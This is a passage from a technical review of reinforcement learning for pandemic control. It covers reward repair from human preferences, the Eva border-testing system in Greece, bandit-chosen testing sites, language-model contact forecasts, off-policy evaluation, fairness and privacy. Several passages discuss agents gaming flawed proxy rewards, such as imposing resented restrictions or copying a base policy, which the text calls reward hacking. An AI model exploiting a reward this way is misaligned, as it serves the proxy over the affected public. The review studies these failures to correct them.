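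Suppose the agent's epidemic has a total proxy reward of −4 and the base policy's has −12, but people prefer the base policy's epidemic because the agent imposed restrictions they would resent. The method assumes that people prefer epidemic 1 to epidemic 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the epidemics' total rewards. Under the proxy reward, they would prefer the agent's epidemic with a probability of 99.97%, so their actual preference shows that the proxy is flawed. The correction could raise the total reward of the base policy's epidemic or lower that of the agent's.

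PBRR chooses between these options through a training loss with three parts,

L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻.

L_pref is large when the corrected reward contradicts people's answers. L⁺ applies to pairs that the proxy ranks correctly and penalises any correction to either epidemic. L⁻ applies to pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly and penalises a correction to the epidemic people prefer. Lowering the score of the agent's epidemic therefore fits the answer in the example with the smallest penalty. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so many answers together can outweigh the L⁺ and L⁻ penalties.

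The extra terms prevent a failure that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues traced in the tomato-watering grid world. Without these terms, the program raised the score of whatever the base policy did, and the agent learned to copy that policy instead of looking for a better one. Removing both terms made the results worse and less stable in all four environments, including the pandemic one.

PBRR works best when the proxy's only error is scoring bad behaviour too highly. Leaving out a penalty causes this kind of error, so the pandemic task suits the method. PBRR also did at least as well as the alternatives when tested on proxies with other errors.

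They report results on a scale where the base policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 1. The best occupancy penalty's −10.24 is about 0.2 on this scale. In the pandemic task, PBRR beat the base policy, and after two rounds it was well ahead of every other method, including that penalty. It was also more stable than learning a whole reward from comparisons, where performance could fall again as more answers were collected. Each result is an average over three runs. When the team trained agents on the repaired reward for longer, the pandemic results stayed the same or improved, but the results in an insulin treatment task eventually got worse.

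In the pandemic task, each round compares each of 79 epidemics from the agent with each of 79 from the base policy, which requires 6,241 answers, or 12,482 over two rounds. At one minute per answer, two rounds would take more than 200 hours. A judge who could give each of a round's 158 epidemics a reliable overall score would finish much sooner, but the designers would then have little need for the comparisons.

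A program answered all of these questions using the true reward, with some randomness, because thousands of expert judgements would have cost too much. The agent therefore received a lot of indirect information about the true reward. The researchers also tuned the reward networks on comparisons that included epidemics from an agent trained on the true reward, but a health authority would not have such an agent. The rival methods that learn from comparisons had the same benefit, so the ranking of these methods is fair, but all of them might do worse in practice.

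The team tested noisier answers, but real judges would also disagree because their values differ. Some would accept a brief early lockdown to save lives, and others would object to any restriction without visible illness. PBRR would fit one reward to all their answers, so the outcome would depend on who the judges were. If most of them liked early restrictions, their answers would give PBRR little basis for correcting the proxy. Using real judges would still have an advantage over a political cost fixed by the experimenters, because people would be judging what the agent actually did. Because the answers were simulated, the experiment cannot show what real judges would decide.

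PBRR doesn't need as good a base policy as a penalty does, because it uses that policy only for contrast. It did at least as well as the other methods even when a network with random weights replaced the base policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the base policy. The proof assumes that the answers are error-free and based on how far each decision fell short of the best one, but the simulated answers were noisy and based on total reward.

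The guarantee doesn't extend to finding the best policy. If the agent already wins every comparison with the base policy, the answers only confirm the current ranking, even if a better policy exists. The paper describes a small example in which learning stops for this reason at a policy that is good but not the best. A full version of the method would then compare other policies, but the experiments don't include this step because it is too hard to compute for complex rewards.

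### Asking about imagined epidemics

PBRR must train and run a new agent in every round, which is slow in a detailed simulator and unacceptable in a real population. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* proposes EARS, a method that collects preferences before any agent exists. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first talk and agree on a short list of measurable quantities, such as the share of people in critical condition and the severity of restrictions, with a plausible range for each. The program then draws random totals within these ranges and treats each set as an imagined epidemic.

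Each question compares two epidemics that differ in at most two quantities, for example one with few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and one with more cases under milder rules. The program picks pairs whose ranking is still uncertain. It learns a weight for each quantity from the answers and uses the weighted sum as the reward. The main experiments used 1,000 error-free answers or 2,000 noisy ones, all generated from a known target reward. In other runs, a language model answered the questions after reading a description of the goals.

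The researchers ranked 500 simulated epidemics by the learned reward and by the target, and measured the agreement with a rank correlation from −1 to 1. A value of 0.5 means that the two rankings agree on three quarters of all pairs. They did not train agents on the resulting rewards. They compared EARS with asking a language model to write the reward directly. The paper reports that EARS matched the target more closely in nearly all comparisons where both methods used the same description, with a traffic task as the exception. Direct prompting failed on the pandemic target that balances restrictions against infections, even with a description produced from the target's own code.

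Ranking epidemics well is weaker evidence than training a good agent. The 500 epidemics came from agents at different stages of training on the target reward, so they may include few of the strange policies that agents find when they exploit a faulty reward. In the experiments with generated answers, the researchers also had to fit a second formula, because a target reward cannot directly score an imagined epidemic. They fitted it to the same 500 epidemics they later used for the evaluation, so the answers already contained information about the test. This problem does not affect the runs in which a language model answered from a description.

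EARS also takes the stakeholder's aims as given. One of its two pandemic targets encourages strict, steady restrictions even when infections are low, behaviour that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count as reward hacking in their own experiment. A close match with the target shows that the method captured what the labeller wanted, but not whether other people would want it.

EARS depends on the first conversation producing a complete list. If the language models leave out public consent, no later question will mention it, so the answers cannot reveal that it is missing. In PBRR, a person watches a whole simulated epidemic and might notice an unpopular lockdown that nobody had thought to measure. Many of the epidemics imagined in EARS are also physically impossible, and the researchers say that only a study with real stakeholders could show whether people can judge them sensibly.

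## From simulated to real populations: behaviour, data and border testing in Greece

In the summer of 2020, a reinforcement-learning system called Eva decided which travellers arriving in Greece had to take a COVID-19 test. INFORMS's *Interpretable O.R. for High stakes Decisions* describes it as the first national-scale reinforcement-learning system deployed against the pandemic. Eva learned from real test results, so the main doubt about the simulated experiments does not apply to it, but its task was much narrower than theirs.

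Greece wanted tourists back but could test only about one arriving household in six. From 6 August to 1 November, it used Eva, a reinforcement learning system, to choose whom to test at all 40 of its entry points. Eva processed about 42,000 arrival forms a day in the peak season. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe the system in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

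### How Eva chose whom to test

Each household submitted a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin, the age group and gender of the person filling it in, and the date and place of entry. Eva used the forms to sort travellers into types. At first, each country was one type. Once a week, Eva used LASSO regression, a statistical method, to search the last two weeks of test results for regions, age groups or genders with clearly more infections than their country's average. Any region it found became a separate type. Travellers came from about 17,000 cities, so making every city a type would have left most types with almost no results. Age and gender never improved the predictions, probably because one person's details stood for a whole household.

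Eva then estimated the share of infected people in each type. This was difficult because only about two tests in 1,000 were positive. If one of 50 travellers from a small country tests positive, the raw rate is 2%, ten times the average, but it depends on one person's result. Bastani and colleagues found that on 1 September, the raw rates were less accurate on average than an estimate of zero for every country.

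They used a method called empirical Bayes, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of similar countries. If P of a type's T recent tests were positive, the estimate is

p̂ = (α + P) / (α + β + T),

where α and β come from all countries under the same entry rules. The group's average is α/(α + β), and the sum α + β sets how many tests that average is worth. Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 199.6, so the average is 0.2% and counts as much as 200 tests. One positive among 50 tests then gives an estimate of about 0.6%. With 100 positives among 5,000 tests, the raw rate is also 2%, but the estimate is 1.9%, because the type has enough results of its own.

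Testing only the types with the highest estimated prevalence would find the most infections that day, but it could miss a new outbreak elsewhere, a weakness Chen and colleagues also found in network testing. Statisticians call this trade-off a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must choose between slot machines with unknown odds. Eva ranked the types by an *optimistic Gittins index*, a score that rises with both the estimated prevalence and the uncertainty of the estimate.

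Laboratories took up to two days to return results, and Eva had to choose all of a day's tests at the start of the day. An ordinary bandit algorithm would have kept choosing the same type, because no result would arrive to change its score. Eva therefore updated its numbers after assigning each test as if an average result had already come back:

α → α + p̂, β → β + 1 − p̂.

For a type with α = 1 and β = 199, assigning 100 tests changes these values to 1.5 and 298.5. The estimate stays at 0.5%, but its variance falls by a third, so the type's score drops and tests go to other types as well. Eva made the same adjustment for tests still at the laboratory.

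Each entry point had its own testing limit. Eva took the type with the highest score, assigned a test to a traveller of that type at the entry point with the most tests left, updated the score and repeated. This saved tests at small entry points for travellers who used only those points. People from North Macedonia, for example, used only a few entry points, while Germans used many. An exact optimisation might have allocated the tests slightly better, but it could have taken too long. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* that Eva started at midnight and had five minutes to send every traveller a code.

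Travellers selected for testing isolated until their results arrived. Laboratories tested samples in groups of five and retested individuals only if their group was positive. At a prevalence of 0.2%, this takes about 21 laboratory tests per 100 people.

For most of the season, about 40% of the tests went to travellers whom a rule based only on estimated prevalence would not have chosen. Using these tests to learn meant that, in the short term, the average estimated prevalence among the people tested was about 20% lower than under such a rule. The team adjusted the algorithm so that every type with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests every two weeks, which they considered enough to tell a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. The distinction is rough, since 500 tests have an 8% chance of finding nobody infected at 0.5% and a 39% chance of finding at least one infected person at 0.1%.

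### How many more infections it found

Nobody knows the test results of travellers whom a different method would have selected. Bastani and colleagues estimated them by *inverse propensity weighting*, which multiplies the infections Eva found in each group by

(chance of a test under the other method) / (chance of a test under Eva).

Suppose 1,000 travellers arrive from country A and 4,000 from country B. Eva allocates 600 tests to travellers from A, which find six infections, and 400 to travellers from B, which find one. Random testing with the same 1,000 tests would reach 20% of all travellers. Those from A would be a third as likely to be tested as under Eva, so the estimate for them is two infections. Those from B would be twice as likely, which also gives two. Random testing would therefore have found about four infections instead of seven.

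The calculation needs no model of how the disease spreads. It works because Eva chose randomly among travellers of the same type at each entry point, and because testing someone at the border doesn't change whether they were infected on arrival. The table shows the estimated number of infections each alternative would have found, as a share of Eva's total. The last three alternatives test travellers in proportion to figures their home countries published.

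| Method | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% | 73.4% |
| Cases per person | 69.0% | 91.5% |
| Deaths per person | 72.7% | 88.8% |
| Share of tests that were positive | 79.7% | 87.1% |

In the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as the rules based on public data. Its advantage shrank in October because fewer tourists came and Greece could test 31% of them instead of 18%. Choosing whom to test matters less when a country can test a larger share of travellers. The October estimates for the rules based on public data have margins of error of 10 to 12 percentage points, so Eva's lead over them that month may be due to chance.

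Bastani and colleagues attribute Eva's lead over these rules to reinforcement learning, but the methods also used different data. Eva used recent test results from people who had just travelled to Greece, while the other rules used national statistics, which often lagged by about nine days and described different people. German visitors, for instance, were younger than the German population. A simple rule that used Eva's border results but set no tests aside for learning would have been a more direct comparison. Without it, the experiment shows that collecting and acting on border data was worthwhile, but not how much the bandit algorithm contributed.

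The researchers also trained models to predict from public data which countries had a prevalence above 0.5%. The models did hardly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.52. Adding the country's identity as an input raised the AUROC to 0.62. Still, all three rules based on public data found more infections than random testing.

### Why border testing is an easier problem

Eva's decisions had almost no delayed effects. Testing a German tourist on Monday doesn't change how many Germans arrive infected on Tuesday. Only information carried over from one day to the next, and it arrived within two days. Eva could therefore learn from each day's roughly 5,300 tests without simulating an epidemic. In the five-person network, by contrast, isolating Cara also protects Dan and Eve, and an agent may not observe the benefit until much later.

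Eva also had the simpler goal of finding as many infected travellers as possible, so someone heading to a remote cottage counted the same as someone about to work in a crowded bar. In Meirom and colleagues' experiments, a supervised network found more infected people than RLGN but contained fewer outbreaks. Eva's published results give the number of infected travellers found, not the number of infections prevented in Greece.

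Network control is also harder to evaluate. In a connected population, a method that isolated different people would have changed who caught the disease afterwards, and researchers cannot estimate those infections by reweighting old test results. They would need either a reliable model of transmission or a trial that compares separate communities.

### Pop-up testing in Columbus

A second field project used a bandit to choose testing sites. In *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding* (2023), Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues report on 16 pop-up testing events in Columbus, Ohio, between August and October 2021. They call the project the first real-world use of bandit algorithms for disease surveillance, although Eva was in use a year earlier.

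Their method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible positivity rates for each site. Before each event, it draws one rate at random from each site's range, and the team goes to the site with the highest draw. Sites with higher positivity in past testing come up more often, but any site can be chosen. The team set the starting ranges from earlier events, local infection and vaccination rates, and expert advice.

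The algorithm chose the testing sites only in the last weeks, when it picked four of seven library branches for one visit each. Its first choice was the branch with the lowest assumed positivity, 5.5%, which can happen when the draws are random. Four visits to different branches are too few to show that the algorithm directed testing towards places with more new diagnoses, as Rayo and colleagues report, especially as an event averaged only about 25 tests. The project did achieve its main purpose, which was to show that staff could set up testing at short notice at sites chosen by a program.

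Neither project let an agent decide on restrictions for a whole population. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* (2025), a review of hospital and public health applications, found no lockdown or mobility policy in practical use that relied solely on reinforcement learning. There is also no known field use of an agent that controls transmission through a contact network.

### When people react to the rules

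The Greek project also measured how people respond to a policy. Officials used Eva's estimates to decide which countries to "grey-list", requiring travellers from them to show a negative test before arrival. A week after a country was listed, arrivals from it were about 39% lower than a statistical model predicted without the measure, and prevalence among those who still came was 44% lower. Together, these imply a drop of about two thirds in infected arrivals. The reduction in travel alone would have produced more than half of that drop.

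A simulator that assumed the number of tourists stayed the same would have missed this effect and its economic cost. Most of the simulators in the earlier experiments, including PandemicSimulator, make similar assumptions about how people respond to the rules. Liu and colleagues' survey describes an exception by Nguyen and Prokopenko, who assume that people don't follow social distancing consistently. Their PPO agent sets an upper limit on compliance, and actual compliance can be lower. Its reward is the monetary value of the years of healthy life saved minus the cost of the measure, under three assumptions about how much society would pay for a healthy year ($10,000, $50,000 and $100,000).

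ContagionRL, the platform presented in *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations*, takes the individual's point of view. One simulated person learns how to avoid infection while 40 others move around a grid without learning anything. At each step, the learner chooses a direction and a level of adherence, a, to precautions such as masks. Adherence multiplies the learner's infection rate by

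ε + (1 − ε)(1 − a),

where ε is the share of the risk that remains with full precautions. If ε is 0.2, full adherence removes 80% of the risk and half adherence removes 40%.

The researchers trained the learner with each of five rewards and measured how long it stayed healthy. One gave a fixed bonus for each healthy step, another depended on the current risk of infection, and a third combined the two. A fourth rewarded distance from the nearest person. The fifth, a "potential field", worked best. In it, other people exert a simulated push on the learner, with infected people pushing hardest, and the learner earns reward for moving in the direction of the combined push, staying healthy and taking precautions.

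Removing either the part of this reward for moving in the right direction or the part for taking precautions made the learner become infected much sooner. Removing the bonus for good health, the repulsion from healthy people or the reward for the size of each movement made no significant difference. The result for precautions is surprising because learners with the simpler rewards adopted strict precautions without being rewarded for them. The benefit of precautions may have been too hard for the learner to detect in a reward with many parts.

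An agent that always moved away from the nearest infected person survived longer than agents trained with each of the three learning algorithms in pairwise statistical tests, although the average survival times were similar. When the other people commuted between home and work instead of moving at random, the trained agent had a regular pattern to learn and did better than the one following the simple rule.

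The platform is less informative about how real people behave. Its precautions have no downside, so taking all of them is always sensible, while real people weigh wearing a mask or missing a party against other things they want. If the whole population were learning, people's choices would also change the epidemic each of them faces, which cannot happen with a single learner.

The paper also reports about 21% fewer infections per step among the other 40 people when the learner used its best policy instead of moving at random. It suggests this is because a healthy learner doesn't infect anyone, but the learner can't infect others under any policy, since a run ends as soon as it catches the disease. More likely, better policies lead to longer runs, which include later stages of the epidemic, when new infections may be less frequent.

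### Predicting contacts with language models

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li et al., 2026) presents GABLE, a system that predicts how a population reacts to restrictions. It starts with diaries from a pre-pandemic French survey in which people listed everyone they met on a weekday. For each week, a large language model receives a person's diary and age, the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and selects which contacts the person would keep. GABLE combines the answers into a contact matrix, a table of how often people from each pair of age groups meet. An epidemic model uses the matrix to simulate the next week, and GABLE passes the new infection figures back to the language model.

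Before the pandemic, people had 12.7 contacts a day on average. For the first French lockdown, three language models predicted between 3.2 and 3.7, close to the 3.4 that other researchers had estimated from mobility data. The prompts did not include the name COVID-19 or the dates.

Mao and colleagues then made four-week forecasts of hospital admissions from 13 starting dates in autumn 2020. They scored each forecast with a measure that penalises both wide ranges and ranges that miss the true figure, so lower scores are better. GABLE averaged 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the same epidemic model with mobility data. At one week, GABLE was no better than a standard statistical forecast, so its advantage came from weeks two to four. The mobility version kept contacts fixed after the starting date, while GABLE updated them every week. A simple formula that reduces contacts as admissions rise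 might have achieved part of this gain, but the researchers didn't test one.

The largest errors occurred just before the second lockdown. The forecasts assumed that restrictions would stay the same, so when the government tightened them, GABLE overestimated contacts by 11% after one week and 50% after four. This weakness matters less for an agent that chooses the restrictions itself. When Mao and colleagues gave GABLE the restrictions that France later adopted, its average error in forecasting admissions was 2.8% after one week and 21.7% after four.

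An agent would also need to know the effects of restrictions that nobody imposed. GABLE predicted that closing schools when France relaxed its second lockdown would have reduced contacts by 15.9%, and that relaxing a week later would have reduced them by only 2.9%, although both options score the same on a standard index of strictness. The difference is plausible, but no observations exist to check it. GABLE can only remove contacts from a diary, so it cannot add the contacts that occur when pupils spend a closed school day with their grandparents.

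The language models may have learned about the French epidemic during their training. The results hardly changed when Mao and colleagues removed further clues from the prompts in one test and revealed the historical episode in another, but they acknowledge that only a new epidemic could show whether prior knowledge affected the results. The number of queries required is another obstacle to using such a system for reinforcement learning. To limit queries, Mao and colleagues used only one language model for forecasts and policy comparisons, whereas Libin and colleagues' agent for 11 districts trained on 100,000 simulated epidemics.

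### A good fit can hide a wrong model

In the French study, Mao and colleagues also ran a version of the epidemic model that used pre-pandemic contacts throughout, as if lockdowns had not changed whom people met. They fitted it to total hospital admissions using a correction factor that scaled overall transmission in each period. The model's total was only about 2% too high, but it overestimated admissions of adults under 65 by 24% and underestimated those of older people by 10%.

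An agent trained in this version could learn to protect the wrong age groups, and checking total admissions would not reveal the problem. The researchers found it because they had left the age-specific figures out of the fitting. With contacts from GPT-4o mini, one of the three language models, the errors were 10% and 3% in the same directions. Contacts based on mobility data also did well, and no version was best for every age group. Other simulators could be tested the same way by holding back data on who fell ill, especially if the agent's measures affect some groups more than others.

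Moving RLGN to larger networks, or Kompella and colleagues' policy to a larger town, was a weaker test than moving to a real population, because the disease still followed the same rules. Eva avoided the problem of transfer by learning from the population it acted on. Learning this way was acceptable because an uninformative test did little harm, unlike an uninformative lockdown.

### What two reviews found

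Bolshov and Chumachenko searched four databases in December 2025 for peer-reviewed journal articles in which a deep reinforcement-learning agent sets restrictions. Of the 512 records they found, ten qualified, and they added three more from reference lists. Six of the 13 studies simulate individuals, six use equations for groups of people or a network, and one combines both approaches. The even split is partly due to the search, which required terms such as "agent-based modeling" or "multi-agent systems".

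According to the review, learned policies did better than hand-written rules and historical measures in a variety of settings. The agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers rarely publish new methods that perform worse than the alternatives. The review doesn't combine the results into an average effect.

Bolshov and Chumachenko's criticisms are more useful. Eleven of the 13 rewards balance the severity of the epidemic against social or economic harm, but they often measure that harm crudely. Some studies estimate lost production, while others subtract points for strict or long restrictions. In a study by Ohi and colleagues, each person who can move around freely adds between 0.8 and 1 unit to the economy.

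The review also found that the studies differed in how carefully they fitted their simulators to data, and that few examined how a policy performs when the disease differs from the one assumed in training. Its table of inputs suggests that few agents had to act without seeing every infection, since only two of the 13 are explicitly limited to detected cases or test results.

Liu and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for work from 2020 to July 2025 and kept 19 of 49 records. They grouped the studies by practical problem: scarce resources, the balance between health and livelihoods, combinations of measures, and coordination between regions. Their survey includes Eva, which falls outside Bolshov and Chumachenko's criteria because those exclude resource allocation. Eva is the only one of the five studies on scarce resources that they describe as deployed. Another of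 the five, on sharing ventilators between US states, assumes that each state starts with as many ventilators as it has intensive-care beds for COVID-19 patients.

Neither review covers the whole field. PubMed omits many machine-learning conferences, and Bolshov and Chumachenko accepted only journal articles and excluded contact tracing. The experiments on contact networks, many of which appeared at conferences, therefore play little part in the reviews' conclusions.

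Bolshov and Chumachenko call for prospective validation, which means testing a policy on events that happen after researchers fix its design. An agent could begin by recording its forecasts and recommendations each week while officials decide as usual. This would test the forecasts, but not the recommendations that officials ignored. To measure the effect of following an agent's advice, researchers would have to choose at random which places use it. Rayo and colleagues say that even evaluating their choice of testing sites would need a large trial of this kind. Such a trial is feasible for testing sites or school districts, but a national lockdown leaves no comparable group outside it.

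## Safety questions when an agent acts on a whole population

An advisory system recommends a measure and leaves the decision to an official, while an autonomous system carries out its own decisions. Eva was autonomous in assigning border tests but advisory on travel restrictions, where it supplied estimates and officials decided. Leaving the decision to officials reduces some of the risks of acting on a whole population but has little effect on others.

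### Learning by trial and error on real people

Trying actions that may turn out badly is harmless in a simulator. In a real population, lifting restrictions at the wrong time could infect thousands of people, many of whom would never know that an experiment had taken place. Training on a real population would also take too long. Kompella and colleagues' agent trained on a million simulated days, or about 2,700 years.

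An exploring agent deliberately repeats choices it rates as poor to learn more about them. Governments don't do this, although they do try new policies, and most had never closed schools and businesses nationwide before 2020. Eva explored only with tests, but *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) warns that even randomized trials of restrictions may not be practical or ethical. Researchers therefore have to judge a new policy largely from records of what authorities did before.

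This is called *off-policy evaluation*. It estimates the reward that one policy would earn, using data collected under another, the behaviour policy. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) considers such use of past data crucial when experiments are expensive or risky. A common method, importance sampling, extends the reweighting of Eva's test results to sequences of decisions. It gives each past epidemic the weight

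w = Π π(a_t | s_t) / b(a_t | s_t),

where the product runs over all decisions, and π and b are the probabilities with which the new policy and the behaviour policy choose the action a_t in the situation s_t.

The ratios multiply from week to week, so estimates for long epidemics need a lot of data. Suppose past governments locked down with probability 1/2 each week, and the new policy is deterministic. If a government made the same choices as the new policy for ten weeks, its epidemic gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and all other epidemics get a weight of zero. On average, only one epidemic in 1,024 matches, so researchers would need many thousands of epidemics for a reliable estimate.

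If governments never took an action in a given situation, more data of the same kind cannot show its effect. An estimate made by reweighting past records may even favour a terrible policy. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), a study of sepsis treatment, gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat them, so the records of those patients get weights close to zero and most of the deaths have almost no effect on the estimate.

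The same could happen with lockdowns. Suppose 60 regions had mild outbreaks, imposed no lockdown and lost 1 point each, while 40 regions had severe outbreaks, locked down and lost 10 points each. A policy of never locking down matches what was done only in the 60 mild regions, so its estimated loss is 1 point per region, compared with an actual average of 4.6. But the policy might have been disastrous in the other 40 regions.

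Another method, fitted Q evaluation, trains a model to predict the future reward of each action. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (2024), also about sepsis, cites experiments in which this was the most accurate and stable method. However, the model's predictions for actions missing from the data are guesses.

Past data can also mislead when it omits information that influenced a decision. For example, a minister may order a lockdown after a worrying call from a hospital that no dataset records. The lockdown then appears to lead to worse results than the case numbers predicted. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation* addresses the case where hidden factors affect only one decision, by calculating a range of possible rewards instead of a single estimate.

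Exponential growth can also bias estimates of a measure's effect. Difference-in-differences, a popular method in economics, compares the change in places that adopted a measure with the change in places that did not. Suppose cases double in a week in two regions, from 200 to 400 in one and from 100 to 200 in the other. If the first region had adopted a measure that had no effect, the method would wrongly attribute 100 extra cases to it. *Policy Evaluation during a Pandemic* (2021) finds that methods comparing places with similar epidemics are likely to do better.

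*SL-BiLEM* (2026) points out that researchers also have no standard way to measure the quality of such what-if estimates. This matters for advisory systems too, because an official who sees only a predicted benefit cannot tell how much to trust it.

### The same error everywhere

If ten regions each have an independent 10% chance of choosing a harmful policy, an average of one will do so, and the chance that all ten will is one in ten billion. If they all use the same agent, which has a 10% chance of choosing a harmful policy, the average is still one region, but there is a 10% chance that all ten fail together. A joint failure is worse than ten separate ones because neighbouring hospitals have no spare beds and no region is following a different policy whose results could reveal the mistake.

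RLGN has weaknesses that could cause a failure of this kind. It bases a person's score mainly on people within a few contacts, and Meirom and colleagues warn that it may do worse if distant parts of a network strongly affect one another. They also leave open how well an agent trained on small networks handles unusual cases in large ones. Every city using the same trained agent would share these weaknesses. A new variant that spread much more easily than the virus in training could also make the policy unreliable in all those cities within weeks.

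However, central human decisions carry the same risk. A health ministry that closes every school in a country also applies one judgement everywhere, and governments may copy each other or rely on the same forecasts. Separate decisions also have a drawback, because infections cross borders. In the simulation by Libin and colleagues, a joint policy for 11 districts prevented more infections than 11 separately trained policies. Evaluations should therefore compare a shared agent with the ministry it would advise or replace, not with ten fully independent authorities. None of the simulated experiments includes this comparison.

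An agent could still spread an error further than a ministry could, because many countries might use the same software. Training a separate agent for each country would not prevent this if all the agents learned from the same simulator. If that simulator underestimated transmission in schools, the agents would all tend to keep schools open too long. Limiting agents to giving advice helps only if officials have other sources of information and sometimes reject the advice. If officials in ten regions routinely approve the same recommendation, the result is the same as if the agent had acted on its own.

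### Who bears the burden and who benefits

Minimising total infections can mean placing most of the burden on a few people. Suppose Dora, a bus driver, meets nine passengers a day who don't meet one another. Each of the ten has a 1% chance of being infectious on any day, an infectious person infects each contact with probability 1/2, and the authority has one test a day. Testing Dora prevents an average of 0.01 × 9 × 1/2 = 0.045 same-day infections, compared with 0.005 for testing a passenger.

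An agent that minimises infections will therefore test Dora every day. Over 30 days, this prevents 1.35 infections, compared with 0.27 if the authority tests a randomly chosen person each day. But if the test wrongly identifies 1% of healthy people as infected, Dora has about a 26% chance of at least one needless quarantine, while her passengers have no such risk because they are never tested. With random testing, each person's chance would be about 3%.

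A rule can also place a heavier burden on people who cooperate. Li, Haddadan and colleagues (2021), in *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Efficient and Implementable Contact Tracing*, choose which contacts of infected people to quarantine by giving each person u the score

w_u = c_u · p_u · Σ q_uv,

where c_u is the probability that u will comply, p_u is the probability that u is infected, and the sum adds the chances of transmission to each of u's contacts who are not yet exposed. If two people are equally dangerous but one is twice as likely to obey, that person's score is twice as high. This makes sense for reducing infections, but it rewards people for having a reputation for ignoring the rules.

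The method can include limits on how many people in each demographic group go into quarantine and on how many are expected to become infected. Li and colleagues report that these limits did not make the results much worse in their simulations.

Vaccination raises a different question, because the people the authority selects are the ones who benefit. Atwood, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Fair treatment allocations in social networks*, simulated outbreaks in a karate club of 34 members, with one vaccination per step. Without vaccination, the club averaged 58 sick days in total, and the best-connected members were most at risk. Vaccinating them first reduced the total to between 25 and 26 and lowered everyone's risk. Members with a medium number of connections were then the worst off. They had more exposure than people on the edge of the network but waited longer for a vaccine than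 those at its centre.

Giving everyone an equal chance of a vaccine doesn't necessarily make their risks equal. Atwood and colleagues also studied a line of 11 people with a single vaccine. If the authority had to use it before the outbreak, no strategy, even a randomised one, could equalise the risks. If it could wait to see who fell ill first, it could equalise them without leaving anyone worse off than under random vaccination. The average risk was then lower than under random vaccination, but still higher than under the policy that minimised infections.

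Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to vaccinate one person at a time in a network with two communities. They measured fairness by comparing the number of vaccinations per new infection in each community and, separately, the communities' health. A simple rule that vaccinated the person with the most infected neighbours kept the most people healthy but was the least fair. An earlier algorithm, A-PPO, distributed vaccines most evenly but prevented the fewest infections. Hu and colleagues' agent achieved the most equal health, partly by switching a vaccination to the other community when it rated someone there almost as highly.

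It is uncertain how much pursuing fairness weakens infection control in these experiments. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022), which introduced A-PPO, reports that A-PPO did better than hand-written rules on both infections and fairness in a similar task. Differences in training or in the network may explain why the results differ.

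Unfairness can also come directly from the reward. *Learning Fair Policies for Infectious Diseases Mitigation using Path Integral Control* (Jia, Park and colleagues, 2025) planned vaccinations and lockdowns for three regions with different incomes, using a mathematical planning method instead of a learning agent. Its cost formula weighted each region's infections and deaths by economic output, so an infection in the richest region counted three times as much as one in the poorest. Without a fairness term, the plan prioritized vaccinating the richest region, although the poorest had a higher death rate. Adding a small penalty for inequality between regions improved fairness by 20% with almost no increase in cost.

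An official who approves each day's list of tests is unlikely to notice these patterns, because one more test for Dora always looks reasonable. Both advisory and autonomous systems would have to report which people and groups have carried the burden over weeks or months.

### The contact records an agent needs

To control an epidemic through a contact network, an authority needs records of who met whom, whether its system only recommends actions or takes them itself. These records can reveal friendships, religious meetings or visits to a lawyer, and for HIV they include sexual partners and people who share needles.

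Meirom and colleagues call privacy a key concern for real-world use. They argue that RLGN needs only combined information about each person's neighbourhood, while some other methods need detailed information about the whole network. They add that other researchers have shown how to preserve privacy when using graph neural networks, but leave applying those methods to future work.

The first part of this argument is only partly convincing. RLGN uses a complete record of past contacts, as well as measures such as betweenness that depend on the whole network. Even a local calculation covers many people. If everyone has 12 contacts and none of them overlap, two layers of the network reach 12 + 12 × 11 = 144 others. Someone also has to collect the records before a program can combine them, and privacy rules limited the researchers to summary statistics.

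Some methods reduce the amount of data needed. RLGN can learn on synthetic networks, so training doesn't require anyone's real contacts. Its results changed little when it used different position measures, which suggests that it might not need all the measures that are based on the whole network. Li and colleagues' scoring rule uses only the contacts of known cases and those contacts' own contacts, and simplified versions that use even less information performed well in simulations.

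Some of Li and colleagues' simplified versions also use *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that adding or changing one person's data alters the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. *Differentially Private Computation of Basic Reproduction Numbers in Networked Epidemic Models* (2023) protects the strength of contacts in this way by adding random noise before calculating R0. *Differentially Private Modeling of Disease Transmission within Human Contact Networks* (2026) applies differential privacy to models of how a disease spreads.

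The guarantee is easier to apply to statistics about a population than to decisions about individuals. Suppose ε is 0.1 and Cara has a 10% chance of being selected for a test. If Ben then tests positive, her chance can rise to only about 11%, even if she urgently needs a test. The authority could respond more strongly if it protected the list of tests only from outsiders, but then people would have no protection from the authority itself.

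### Using the same method to spread influence

Meirom and colleagues also trained RLGN to spread an idea or product as widely as possible. At each step, the agent chose a few people to try to persuade, and each attempt succeeded with a fixed probability. Anyone who was persuaded could then persuade their contacts. The agent could see that someone had been persuaded only if that person revealed it, for example by using a coupon.

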